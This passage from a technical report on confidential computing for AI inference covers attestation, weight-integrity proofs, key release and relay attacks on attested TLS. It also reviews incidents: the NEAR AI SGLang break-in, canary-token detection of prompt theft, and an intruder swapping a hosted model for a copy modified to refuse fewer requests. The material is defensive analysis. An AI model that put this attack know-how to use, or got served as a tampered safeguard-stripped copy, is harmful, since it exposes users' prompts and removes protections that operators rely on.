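The hash of the last block is the root hash. The builder puts it in the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the hashes leading up to the root and returns an error if any of them differ. The guest can therefore detect any change the host makes to the blocks it reads, without hashing the whole disk before it starts. Temporary files need a separate writable area, which the guest can encrypt with a key that it discards at shutdown.

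Run-time registers record what the guest loads but do not block anything. A register's final value is a single hash, and a verifier cannot tell from it what was loaded, so the guest also sends an event log that lists each item and its hash. The verifier recomputes the final hash from the log, compares it with the register in the signed report, and then decides whether each item is acceptable. The log needs no signature of its own, because a false log would produce a different hash. Phala's dstack toolkit uses this method to record the file that lists an application's containers.

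Measured code can also check a hash itself. For example, a start-up program on the verified disk might contain the hash of one container image and run only an image that matches it.

All three methods can fail if a file refers to something by name instead of by hash. The owner of a container image called "server:latest" can later give that name to a different image. If the measured file lists only the name, the operator can replace the inference server without changing the measurement. Settings that the operator fills in at launch create the same problem, since one of them might turn on logging or redirect traffic. Miller describes the hunt for backdoors as a search for such gaps, where the host could change what runs or what it can reach without changing the attestation evidence.

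### Proving which weights are served

Suppose an operator says it serves a particular open model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. The operator could prove its claim as follows:

1. The model's developer publishes a hash of every weight file. The operator lists these hashes in a manifest, along with hashes of the tokenizer, the serving settings and the chat template, which is the format in which the server presents a conversation to the model.
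2. The operator puts a hash of the manifest in the kernel's command line.
3. A loader program on the verified disk checks the manifest against that hash. It then copies each weight file into private memory, hashes the copy, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the manifest.
4. The loader sends that same copy to the GPU.
5. The user calculates the launch measurement that the published firmware, kernel, start-up files and command line should give, and compares it with the report. The user also compares the manifest's hashes with the developer's.

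In step 4, the loader must not read the file from the host's storage again. Otherwise, the host could supply the genuine file for hashing and an altered one for loading. Storing the weights on a dm-verity disk also prevents this substitution, because the kernel checks every read. If the loader can hash 2 gigabytes a second, checking the weights takes 70 seconds each time the server starts, and several processor cores can share the work.

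The proof also fails if someone can replace the weights after the loader has checked them. SGLang, the inference server that NEAR AI used, has an administrative route for updating weights. An operator who can call it may be able to serve a different model without changing the launch measurement, so a verifier needs to confirm that the measured configuration blocks that route.

Real services have made mistakes of this kind. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports on an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed even though the service was running the wrong model or nobody had checked its generation settings.

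Users would not necessarily notice a substitution from the quality of the answers. An advisory published under the name of the hosting company Prime Intellect, *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, describes how an intruder replaced a model for just over two days with a copy modified to refuse fewer requests. The modification did not affect the copy's scores on two capability benchmarks. But on one set of 100 test prompts, the original refused 98 and the copy refused 1. On another set of 240, the original refused 198 and the copy refused none.

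Nothing in the advisory suggests that this service used a confidential VM. A measured loader would have rejected the modified files, but it would not have stopped an intruder already running code inside the VM from overwriting the weights after the check.

Developers of closed models can publish a hash of the weights without revealing the weights themselves. Users can then check whether the model has changed. If a safety evaluator confirms that it tested weights with the same hash, users also know that its results apply to the model they are using. Without that confirmation, outsiders know nothing about the weights except their hash.

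### The NEAR AI break-in

A bug in a service's software can expose users' data even if they have identified that software correctly. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy and reached an administrative route of SGLang that had no password. According to Miller, SGLang's weight-update route can execute data it receives as code.

Orca Security had already found similar flaws in SGLang. If the operator exposed certain features, anyone on the network could run code on the SGLang server without logging in. These flaws also came from unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding program objects from incoming data in a way that can execute code.

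NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an attacker ran code on one inference server and used it to reach other parts of the company's infrastructure. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. On 8 November, the attacker could also have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

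The launch measurement would not have revealed the break-in, because it happened after launch. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the virtual machine.

The company fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials. The patched image has a different measurement, so users also need to stop accepting the old measurement.

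Isolation can make such a break-in harder to investigate. The operator's ordinary monitoring tools cannot read the VM's memory, and running a monitoring program inside the VM adds more code that can read prompts.

### The canary study and Phala

The evidence against Phala and several other providers came from a test that did not depend on attestation. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, presented the results of planting canary tokens in AI prompts. Canary tokens are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

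*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that researchers sent about two million prompts between July and November, each with a unique web link and fake credentials for Amazon's cloud. The credentials belonged to an empty account. If anyone tried to use them, the researchers could work out which prompt that person had read.

The researchers found that attackers had stolen data from three inference providers, with the earliest theft starting in mid-July. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them.

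In the largest breach, the attacker copied every test prompt sent during several short periods in late October. These included prompts that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. If users had encrypted their prompts directly to a TEE, an attacker copying traffic outside the TEE would have obtained only ciphertext.

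The study also found that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could change the answers even if the model's weights were as advertised. It found that some sellers on an inference marketplace offered low prices and then logged the prompts they received.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter's notice links to a preliminary incident report by Phala.

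Miller says a TEE should have stopped the theft at Phala, but the breached server was in developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed a way into Phala's systems and found one through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

Kang writes that the attacker could read requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed. This is consistent with Miller's account, since hardware cannot protect a prompt that software lets out of the protected environment.

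A verifier can detect a bypass mode if the setting is part of the measured configuration and the verifier accepts only the production configuration. If the operator can change the setting without affecting the attestation evidence, the verifier cannot detect the change. Customers who reach a provider through an ordinary gateway may never check an attestation report, and in that case measuring the setting does not protect them.

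Miller notes that TEE providers are overrepresented among the companies OpenRouter removed, given how little of its traffic they handle. But three companies are too few to judge whether TEE providers are more or less secure than others. The method also misses attackers who read prompts but don't use the fake credentials in them. Even so, such tests are a useful addition to attestation because they can reveal leaks that the verifier did not know to look for. OpenRouter is adapting the tests to run continuously.

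### What volunteer audits flagged and missed

NEAR AI publishes its code and deployment settings, and outsiders had examined them before the break-in. Miller reports that teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September, it added that NEAR AI's proxy was the only barrier between those routes and outside requests.

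The reviewers missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy had a flaw, which together made an attack possible. In its account of the incident, teemoon acknowledged that it had noted the unprotected routes but overlooked both of these flaws. A public review had reported the missing password more than two months before the attacker arrived.

A reviewer with no special access found half of the problem, which is fairly good evidence for publishing code. It is weaker evidence that publishing code makes a service safe, because there were dozens of images to review in about four months, and each new one could introduce a new flaw. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, also missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

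Miller knows of only one professional audit that covers this software, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI both build on. None of the private inference providers that Miller knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in this software.

### From source code to a measurement

An audit of source code helps users only if the server runs the audited code. A computer runs a binary, which a compiler produces from the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever controls compilation can add functions that are not in the published source.

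They recommend reproducible builds, where anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same binary. One party builds the program and publishes the result. Others build it themselves, compare the hashes and discard their copies. For a confidential VM, they can also calculate the launch measurement of the finished image and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

Many builds give a different result each time they run. A tool may write the current date into a file, or download whichever version of a library is newest. To make a build reproducible, developers have to keep each of these inputs constant. Building a machine image often involves compiling the program, packaging it as a container and turning the container into the image, and all three steps have to be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Bazel as an example of a build tool that supports reproducible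 builds.

If a build is not reproducible, an expert can use a program such as BinDiff to compare the binary with what the source should produce. This takes more skill than checking a reproducible build, and a small malicious change can be hard to find among many harmless differences.

Another option is for the organisation that built the software to sign it. Users can then check who approved the binary, but not what is in it. A dishonest operator could also sign a special version and give it to only one customer.

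A transparency log makes such targeting harder. It is a public list of releases, and the operator can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. A careful client refuses any server whose measurement is not in the log. The log uses a tree of hashes, much like a verified disk, so a server can prove that its release is listed without sending the whole list. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. The operator might still show different logs to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the copies they receive.

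| Evidence | What a user learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | What the code is supposed to do | Whether the server runs that code |
| Reproducible build | Which source produced the binary | Flaws in the source or the build tools |
| Binary analysis | Whether the binary seems to match the source | Changes that the analyst misses |
| Signed build | Who approved the binary | What the binary does |
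| Transparency log | That the operator released the same binary publicly | Whether anyone has inspected it |

### Apple's published images

Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple's larger AI models, is the best-known use of a transparency log for AI. Apple built it on its own server chips instead of confidential VMs, and its security model is similar to the iPhone operating system's. Apple publishes the software image of every production release in a log, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that attest to running a published image.

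*OpenPcc* gives Apple only partial credit for reproducible builds. Researchers can download an image, inspect it, and use the log to confirm that it is the one in use. But Apple has published only some of the source code and build process, so outsiders cannot rebuild the image. They have to look for backdoors in the binary, which is slower than reading the source.

Apple also routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. An attacker who takes over a server can read the requests it handles but cannot use IP addresses to link them to particular people. This makes it harder to target one person, even through a flaw that every reviewer missed.

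Even with the log, users have to trust Apple that a published image is really running, because Apple vouches for its own hardware. *OpenPcc* raises this objection against both Apple and Google. Phala and NEAR AI are better placed here because other companies make their processors and GPUs. But Apple has done more to encourage outside scrutiny, and in 2024 it offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute.

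### Compromised build tools

Reproducible builds let others detect code that a builder secretly added, provided they rebuild the program with clean tools. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same malicious binary and their hashes will match.

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added the instructions for inserting the backdoor to the new compiler. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source of either program. One defence is to build the compiler using a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results.

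Attackers can usually do something simpler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that SGX enclave developers were downloading build utilities over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced a utility with one that added malicious code to every enclave it built.

In 2024, a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a widely used Linux compression package. The attacker had hidden part of it in the package's official release files and left that part out of the public code repository. Someone reviewing the repository would have missed that part, and a reproducible build from the release files would have included the backdoor every time. A confidential VM image can contain hundreds of such packages, and its launch measurement identifies their contents whether or not they include a backdoor.

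### Smaller images and separate privileges

The easiest way to reduce this risk is to remove software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing each one. This removes shells, package managers and other tools an intruder could use. It helps less with the inference server, which is large and essential to the service. At NEAR AI, a minimal image would still have contained the vulnerable program.

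Operators can also remove functions from the programs they keep. A service that never updates its weights while running does not need a route for doing so. Operators could have prevented this particular attack by blocking that route, without replacing SGLang.

Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains by taking over one program. The proxy that holds the decryption keys can run in a different VM from the inference server, or at a different privilege level within the same VM. An attacker who breaks into the inference server then cannot steal the keys, but can still read the prompts that the server is processing. Anthropic's design, with its small loader in a separate VM, goes further by keeping most of the server away from decrypted data, although the programs that the server sends to the AI chip still have to handle that data.

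An inference server that cannot open its own outgoing connections has fewer ways to send prompts to an attacker. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host. An attacker could still try to hide data in ordinary answers, which have to leave the VM.

### Formally verified inference code

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than review because a proof covers every execution within its model, not only those a reviewer thought to examine. Kang presents two designs, Verity and Bastion, that apply formal verification to confidential inference.

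Verity is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 0.6 billion parameters. The proof establishes that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. It also covers how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

Memory reuse matters because a model server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. In Kang's example, Alice sends a medical record and Bob then uses the same server. If the server reads entries left over from Alice's request, her data could affect Bob's answer. A check for ordinary memory errors would not find this bug, because the program might be allowed to read all the memory it accesses. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that a leaked cache can be enough to reconstruct a user's prompt, and its design wipes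 the cache before the answer leaves the server.

Bastion starts with an existing program, llama2.c, which runs Llama 2 models in about 1,000 lines of C. Kang's team and its collaborators left the source unchanged and proved that the compiled program cannot create, modify or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it should hold even if the compiler was compromised.

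Bastion's proof applies to any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B format, so the team does not need a new confidentiality proof for each model. But the proof would still hold if an operator changed the weights, so it does not establish deployment integrity. A service would also need to check a hash of the weights.

Neither design is close to the software that commercial providers run. Bastion's proof covers a program that runs without a GPU, so it does not have to deal with NVIDIA's driver or closed CUDA code. SGLang and vLLM are far larger, and developers change them often, so a proof would need updating with each release. The results also depend on stated assumptions, which a flaw in the processor could violate.

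Verification seems most practical for small components that change rarely, such as the request proxy or the program that checks the weights. A proxy proven never to forward outside requests to administrative routes would have blocked the attacker's path at NEAR AI, even with the flaw in SGLang unfixed. In the meantime, operators can block unused routes and outgoing connections, and clients can refuse any server whose measured settings allow a bypass mode.

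## Checking a report, releasing keys and securing the connection

An attestation report protects a prompt or a model only if a program, called the verifier, checks the report properly before handing anything over. The verifier can accept a false claim even when the hardware works correctly.

Private Processing, Meta's service for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, had several problems of this kind. It summarises unread messages and suggests wording on servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says the aim is to do this without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to the messages. The user's phone checks the server's report before sending anything. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before its launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several of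 the 28 were checks that the phone left out or did only partly.

### The checks in order

| Step | What the verifier confirms | What it could wrongly accept without this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates and revocation | The signing key's certificate leads to the manufacturer's root, and the manufacturer has not revoked it | A key that the attacker made up, or one known to be stolen |
| 2. Signature | The key signed these exact bytes | A genuine report with altered fields |
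| 3. Freshness | The report contains a random number that the verifier has just sent | An old report copied from a machine that the attacker once broke into |
| 4. Firmware versions | The versions meet the minimum and match the certificate | A machine with a published firmware flaw |
| 5. Policy bits | Debugging is off and the required protections are on | The approved image, running with its memory open to the host |
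| 6. Measurement | It matches a reference value | Genuine hardware running the attacker's software |
| 7. Guest-supplied data | It contains the hash of the public key that the verifier is about to use | An honest machine's report, presented by a dishonest one |

The verifier establishes who signed the report in the first two steps because it can't rely on the report's contents until it knows that. For Intel TDX, step 6 also covers the run-time registers and their event log.

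Before the review, Private Processing's reports contained nothing from the phone that asked for them, so the phone could not do step 3. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one confidential VM once could have copied its report and connection keys and set up a fake server anywhere. Phones would have accepted the old report indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone's connection in every report.

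The phone checked only the firmware versions stated in the report, which compromised firmware can falsify. An attacker who held the signing key for an old version could have reported a newer version and attached AMD's genuine certificate for the old key. AMD's keys are specific to each firmware version, but a verifier can detect the false version only if it also checks the version in the certificate, as Meta's client now does.

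In August 2026, Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential data, disclosed a fault in step 7. On AMD servers, its software could accept a report whose guest-supplied data was empty or missing. Nothing then connected the report to the key in use, so a report relayed from any approved machine could pass. Cocos AI rated the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10.

Trail of Bits also found that the phone would have accepted any genuine AMD server running the right image, even one outside Meta's data centres. Meta has since added controls on which processors the phone accepts, and it now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs.

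Two other flaws would have gone undetected by all seven checks because they involved data that the measurement left out. Private Processing loaded a file of environment variables (settings that Linux passes to programs) after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have set one of these variables to make the system load code that copied every message. The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, so the host could have described fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the variables and has the VM's bootloader verify the tables. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity, and Meta published its reasons for leaving them.

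### Who does the checking

In the standard vocabulary for attestation, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party is the person or program that acts on the result. *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's account of Cocos AI's design, explains that the relying party can send the evidence to a verifier itself, or the server can obtain a signed result in advance and show it like a passport. In Cocos AI, the user's own command-line tool verifies the evidence using a policy file that the user supplies.

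| Who checks | What joins the user's trusted computing base |
|---|---|
| The user's device | The application's code and its source of reference values |
| The provider | The provider's word |
| A chip maker's service | The service's software, its staff and the key that signs its results |
| An independent service | The same, at another organisation |

When a provider checks its own servers and displays a "verified" badge, users have only the provider's promise to rely on. The check may still help the provider find misconfigured machines.

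Intel and NVIDIA both run verification services. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security firm CENSUS, describes using them to test confidential VMs with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Relying on such a service adds to the trusted computing base, even though the user already relies on the company's chips. The service signs its results with its own key, and anyone who stole that key could approve machines without attacking any chip.

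Checking on the user's device avoids this, but it relies on the application's developer to include the checks. Meta, which writes WhatsApp, could in principle ship a version that skips them. Outside researchers could examine that version on users' phones, whereas a secret change on a server would be much harder to notice.

The verifier's list of reference values needs as much protection as its code, because anyone who can add an entry can make any software pass. Meta has the phone check each measurement against a transparency log run by another company, currently Cloudflare.

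Keeping the list correct is tedious. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that updating any component changes the value of the register that records it, and that the combinations multiply. For example, a service with three versions of the guest firmware, four kernels and two sets of start-up options could have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 valid launch measurements. It may be tempting to accept anything the operator has signed instead, but then whoever holds the signing key decides what passes.

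Tools that generate the list can also get it wrong. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies generated by Contrast, its confidential container platform, did not detect every substitution of a container image. The company rated the flaw critical.

### Releasing the key to a model's weights

A model owner can apply the same checks to protect its weights. It stores them in encrypted form and gives the decryption key to a key service, which releases it only to an approved machine:

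1. A program in the confidential VM opens an encrypted connection to the key service and checks the service's identity.
2. The VM creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It requests a report containing a hash of the public key and a random number from the service, then sends the report and the public key.
3. The key service checks the report, including whether its policy allows that measurement to have this particular key.
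4. The service encrypts the weight key to the VM's public key. Only the VM can decrypt it.

The fourth step protects the weight key even if someone breaks the connection from the first step. An attacker who relays the messages obtains only ciphertext, and if they replaced the public key with their own, it would not match the hash in the report. The connection is still useful because it keeps an impostor from sending the VM a false key along with different weights.

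The signed data has to tie the public key to the software as well as to the machine. Constellation, an older product from Edgeless Systems, tied the connection key to a trusted platform module but not to that module's record of what had booted. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023), an insider at the cloud provider could therefore have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster.

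Containers create a similar difficulty. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two groups of containers in the same VM have the same launch measurement, because it covers only what is present when the VM launches. If the key service checked only that measurement, any container could fetch any other container's secrets. The company's c8s system therefore also checks the container's image and startup arguments. A container that runs the right image with different arguments can read the encrypted weights but gets no key.

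### Where the key service runs

The model owner can run the key service on its own premises, so that no outsider handles the key before its release. But every new inference server then has to reach the owner's machines to get the key, and the owner has to secure those machines against its own staff and outside hackers.

Using the cloud provider's key management service is easier and usually more reliable. But the provider then operates both the server that requests the key and the service that controls its release. Attestation still protects the weights from other customers and from most of the provider's employees. It does little against the provider itself, which could release the key without any report.

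The third option, used by c8s, is to run the key service inside its own confidential VM. The model owner checks the service's report before giving it the key, so the hardware operator should not be able to read the key. But if the key service's VM and the inference server's VM use the same kind of processor, a single hardware flaw can expose the key in either one. Someone with a stolen attestation key could pose as the key service to the model owner, or as an inference server to the key service.

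Such a service also loses its memory when it restarts, and attackers may be able to exploit the recovery. In Contrast, a component called the Coordinator holds secrets for other programs. GitLab Advisory Database's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes how an attacker could start a Coordinator that passed validation but used a secret seed the attacker had chosen. If the attacker redirected a customer's traffic to it, the customer could mistake it for the real one. The Coordinator's measured code was genuine, and the fault lay in the data it accepted during recovery.

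### Why editing the policy is as good as holding the key

Wherever the key service runs, anyone who can edit its policy can obtain the weights. They can write a small program that requests the key, decrypts the weights and copies them to an ordinary disk, then add the program's measurement to the policy and run it on a confidential VM. Every check passes because the processor is genuine, the firmware is current and the measurement is in the policy.

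The same applies to anyone with indirect control over the policy. If the policy accepts all images that a build system has signed, an engineer who can make the build system sign something can get the weights. Confidential AI presents it as an advantage that c8s can combine network rules, key permissions and audit rules in a single policy. A single policy is easier to review than three separate ones, but it is also a more valuable target.

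A model owner can require several people to approve each change to the key service's policy and can record changes in a public log. The owner can also build the policy into the key service's measured image. Changing the policy would then change the key service's measurement, and the owner would have to check the new version and give it the key again. Building in the policy suits an inference service with few releases better than one that changes its inference server every week.

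### Retiring flawed images

After an operator fixes a bug in its software, the old image still has the same measurement and can still produce valid reports, so a dishonest operator could deliberately run it again. At NEAR AI, for example, the operator could run the unpatched image, exploit the bug that the November attacker used, and read prompts while users saw a measurement they had approved.

Verifiers therefore have to remove old measurements soon after each fix. If an application accepts every release from the past 12 weeks, an operator can exploit a flaw for up to 12 weeks after publishing the fix. But an application that accepts only the newest image will refuse honest servers that are still updating. If the accepted measurements are compiled into the application, as in the journal application that jer and extro describe, copies that users have not updated will keep accepting the old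 image.

AMD's identity block, which an owner signs to approve an image, has a field for the guest's own security version number. A verifier can therefore set a minimum version instead of listing every bad measurement.

Meta gives its releases expiry dates and can also revoke them. Its confidential VMs check each other's reports, so they need the correct date, but a malicious host could set the clock back to make an expired release look current. To prevent this, each VM gets an authenticated time from the network when it starts and then relies on a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot influence.

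Key services need the same discipline, and delay does more harm there. Removing a flawed image from the policy prevents future releases of the key to that image, but an attacker who has already used it to copy the weights keeps them, and encrypting the weights again with a new key does not protect that copy.

### RAND's highest security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels for protecting weights. A developer at level 4 should be able to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which in practice means states. Level 5 concerns the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

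RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves among the available products. Buying one of them is not enough at either level, because a state could afford to tap a memory bus or recruit an employee who can edit the key service's policy.

For level 5, the 2024 report calls for hardware that would hold the weights and offer only an interface for inference, just as a hardware security module lets users use keys without extracting them. No such product exists yet. The report also recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store weights, which would help even if a key were released by mistake. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 162 days to copy out.

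### Tying a connection to a report

Users reach a confidential VM over the internet, usually through TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the user's program (the client) and the server each send a random number and half of a key exchange. Both sides compute a shared secret from these halves. The server then sends its certificate and signs a record of the handshake so far, which shows that it holds the private key matching the certificate. The two sides use the secret and that record to derive the keys that encrypt the actual data.

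Attested TLS adds the report to this handshake. In the version of Cocos AI that Miladinovic and colleagues describe, the client sends a random 64-byte number. The VM generates a new key pair and requests a report with this value in the guest-supplied field:

report data = SHA3-512(public key, random number)

The hash is 64 bytes long, so it fills the field exactly. The VM puts the report inside a certificate for the new key. The client checks the report, recomputes the hash and confirms that the server can sign with the matching private key. If all three checks pass, they show that an approved VM produced this public key in response to the client's request.

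The report proves which public key the VM supplied, but it cannot prove that only the VM has the private key. So the report alone doesn't show that the approved VM is at the other end of the connection.

### Seven ways to bind a report, and why they fail

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at the Technical University of Dresden, led two studies of this problem using the proof tool ProVerif. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) analysed seven values that a server could put in the report during the handshake. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another.

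| What the report contains | Systems that used it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta's earlier design | Only to forward messages |
| A separate random number for attestation | None named | Only to forward messages |
| An early exporter, computed from the client's first message | None named | Only to forward messages |
| The server's public key | None named | The server's private key |
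| The attestation number and the early exporter | None named | Only to forward messages |
| The attestation number and the public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, an industry prototype and Meta's updated design | The server's private key |
| All three of the attestation number, the public key and the early exporter | An early draft standard | The server's private key |

If the report omits the public key, the attacker forwards the client's message to a genuine confidential VM, receives a valid report and presents it with a certificate for their own key. The early exporter doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the first message, which the attacker can forward unchanged.

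If the report includes the public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. An attacker who has stolen it can carry out their own key exchange with the client and sign it with that key. The report and signature are both valid, so the client encrypts its prompt with a secret it shares with the attacker.

Including a hash of the shared secret in the report would stop this attack. The attacker has one secret with the client and a different one with the genuine VM, so the VM's report would contain the wrong hash. But the hash would not tie the report to the keys that encrypt the prompt. Those keys depend on a record of the whole handshake, including the certificate that carries the report, so a report tied to them would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar and his co-authors conclude that a report sent during the handshake can be tied at most to the temporary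 keys that protect the handshake.

### How serious is the need for a private key?

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI as affected on both AMD and Intel servers. It rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as local and highly complex.

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but argue that an attacker must break the VM's memory isolation to get the private key. An attacker who can do that may be able to read prompts directly. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the handshake ended.

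These are good reasons to think the attack is difficult against Cocos AI, but they do not apply to every service. An operator might create the private key outside the VM and load it at run time, or use one key for months. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds that a weak random number generator could make the key predictable. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors had a fault that made them return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The attestation report does not record how the guest generated its key, so a verifier cannot detect any of these problems.

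The same draft compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks such as BadRAM and Fabricked, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because TEE.fail let researchers forge any Intel report but has no score, since the manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope. A relay attack, by comparison, exposes the connections that the attacker manages to intercept.

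### How the affected organisations responded

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI has since adopted a design that ties the report to the handshake keys.

In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory confirming that Contrast's attestation was vulnerable to relay attacks, with a severity of 7.4. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September. That month, another vendor, Privasys, switched from sending reports during the handshake to sending them afterwards.

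The random number that Meta added after Trail of Bits' review prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but not from relaying a new one. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack in its review, although its 2026 article recommends tying reports to a value derived from the handshake record. Sardar's July slides list Meta among the systems that use the TLS random number, while the September draft lists an updated specification that uses a separate random number and the server's public key. The draft still calls Meta's system vulnerable, but by its own analysis the attacker would now need a private key, which makes the attack much harder. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper continues to describe an attested TLS connection between the phone and the confidential VM.

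The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. One proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its writers in July, and the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype the same week. A successor proposal is still under discussion, but Sardar and his colleagues consider it vulnerable too because its binding contains no shared secret. Reddy (2026) announced a separate draft that addresses a related gap, which is that verifiers check the attestation evidence and the connection's private key independently.

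Sardar favours sending the report after the handshake, when both sides already have the final keys and the report can include a value derived from them. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, 2026), but formal analysis of it was still under way, and Sardar is one of the people proposing it as a standard. One practical drawback is that the connection opens before the client has checked the server, so the client must hold back the prompt until the check is complete.

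### Diversion to a compromised machine

Better binding does not prevent diversion attacks, in which the client connects to the wrong machine and that machine produces an acceptable report of its own. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) trace these attacks to attested TLS protocols that replace the server's ordinary certificate with a report. The client then checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. One compromised TEE anywhere could therefore endanger every connection that accepts the same software.

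The attack requires a compromised machine. Sardar (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one server and diverts a client to that server. Sending the report after the handshake would not stop this attacker, who could sign a report for the new connection too.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes two ways to substitute a server: using a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts, or copying the state that lets a genuine server receive the data. A defence against one may not prevent the other.

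*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a real threat only if the connection reaches a machine where a physical attack is feasible, and proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. It also treats binding the server's certificate to the report as a robust defence against relay attacks. The ProVerif results appear to contradict this because they rest on a different assumption about how the private key could leak. *TEE Anchor* assumes that only a physical attack could leak the key, and rules such attacks out by establishing who owns the machine, while the ProVerif analysis allows the key to leak for any reason.

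A client can check an ordinary certificate as well as the report. This stops an outsider with a compromised server from posing as the service, unless they have also stolen the certificate's private key. It does not stop the operator, who holds a valid certificate and can choose where to send the traffic. To guard against the operator, the client needs a list of known chips or a proof of location, both of which have limits.

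*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends another remedy, which is to check each VM first, give it a secret, and then use that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. The method resembles key release and defeats a simple relay. Van Lare also claims that it makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not pass attestation, but an impostor with a stolen attestation key could pass and would receive the secret.

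### The flaw in Venice's encryption

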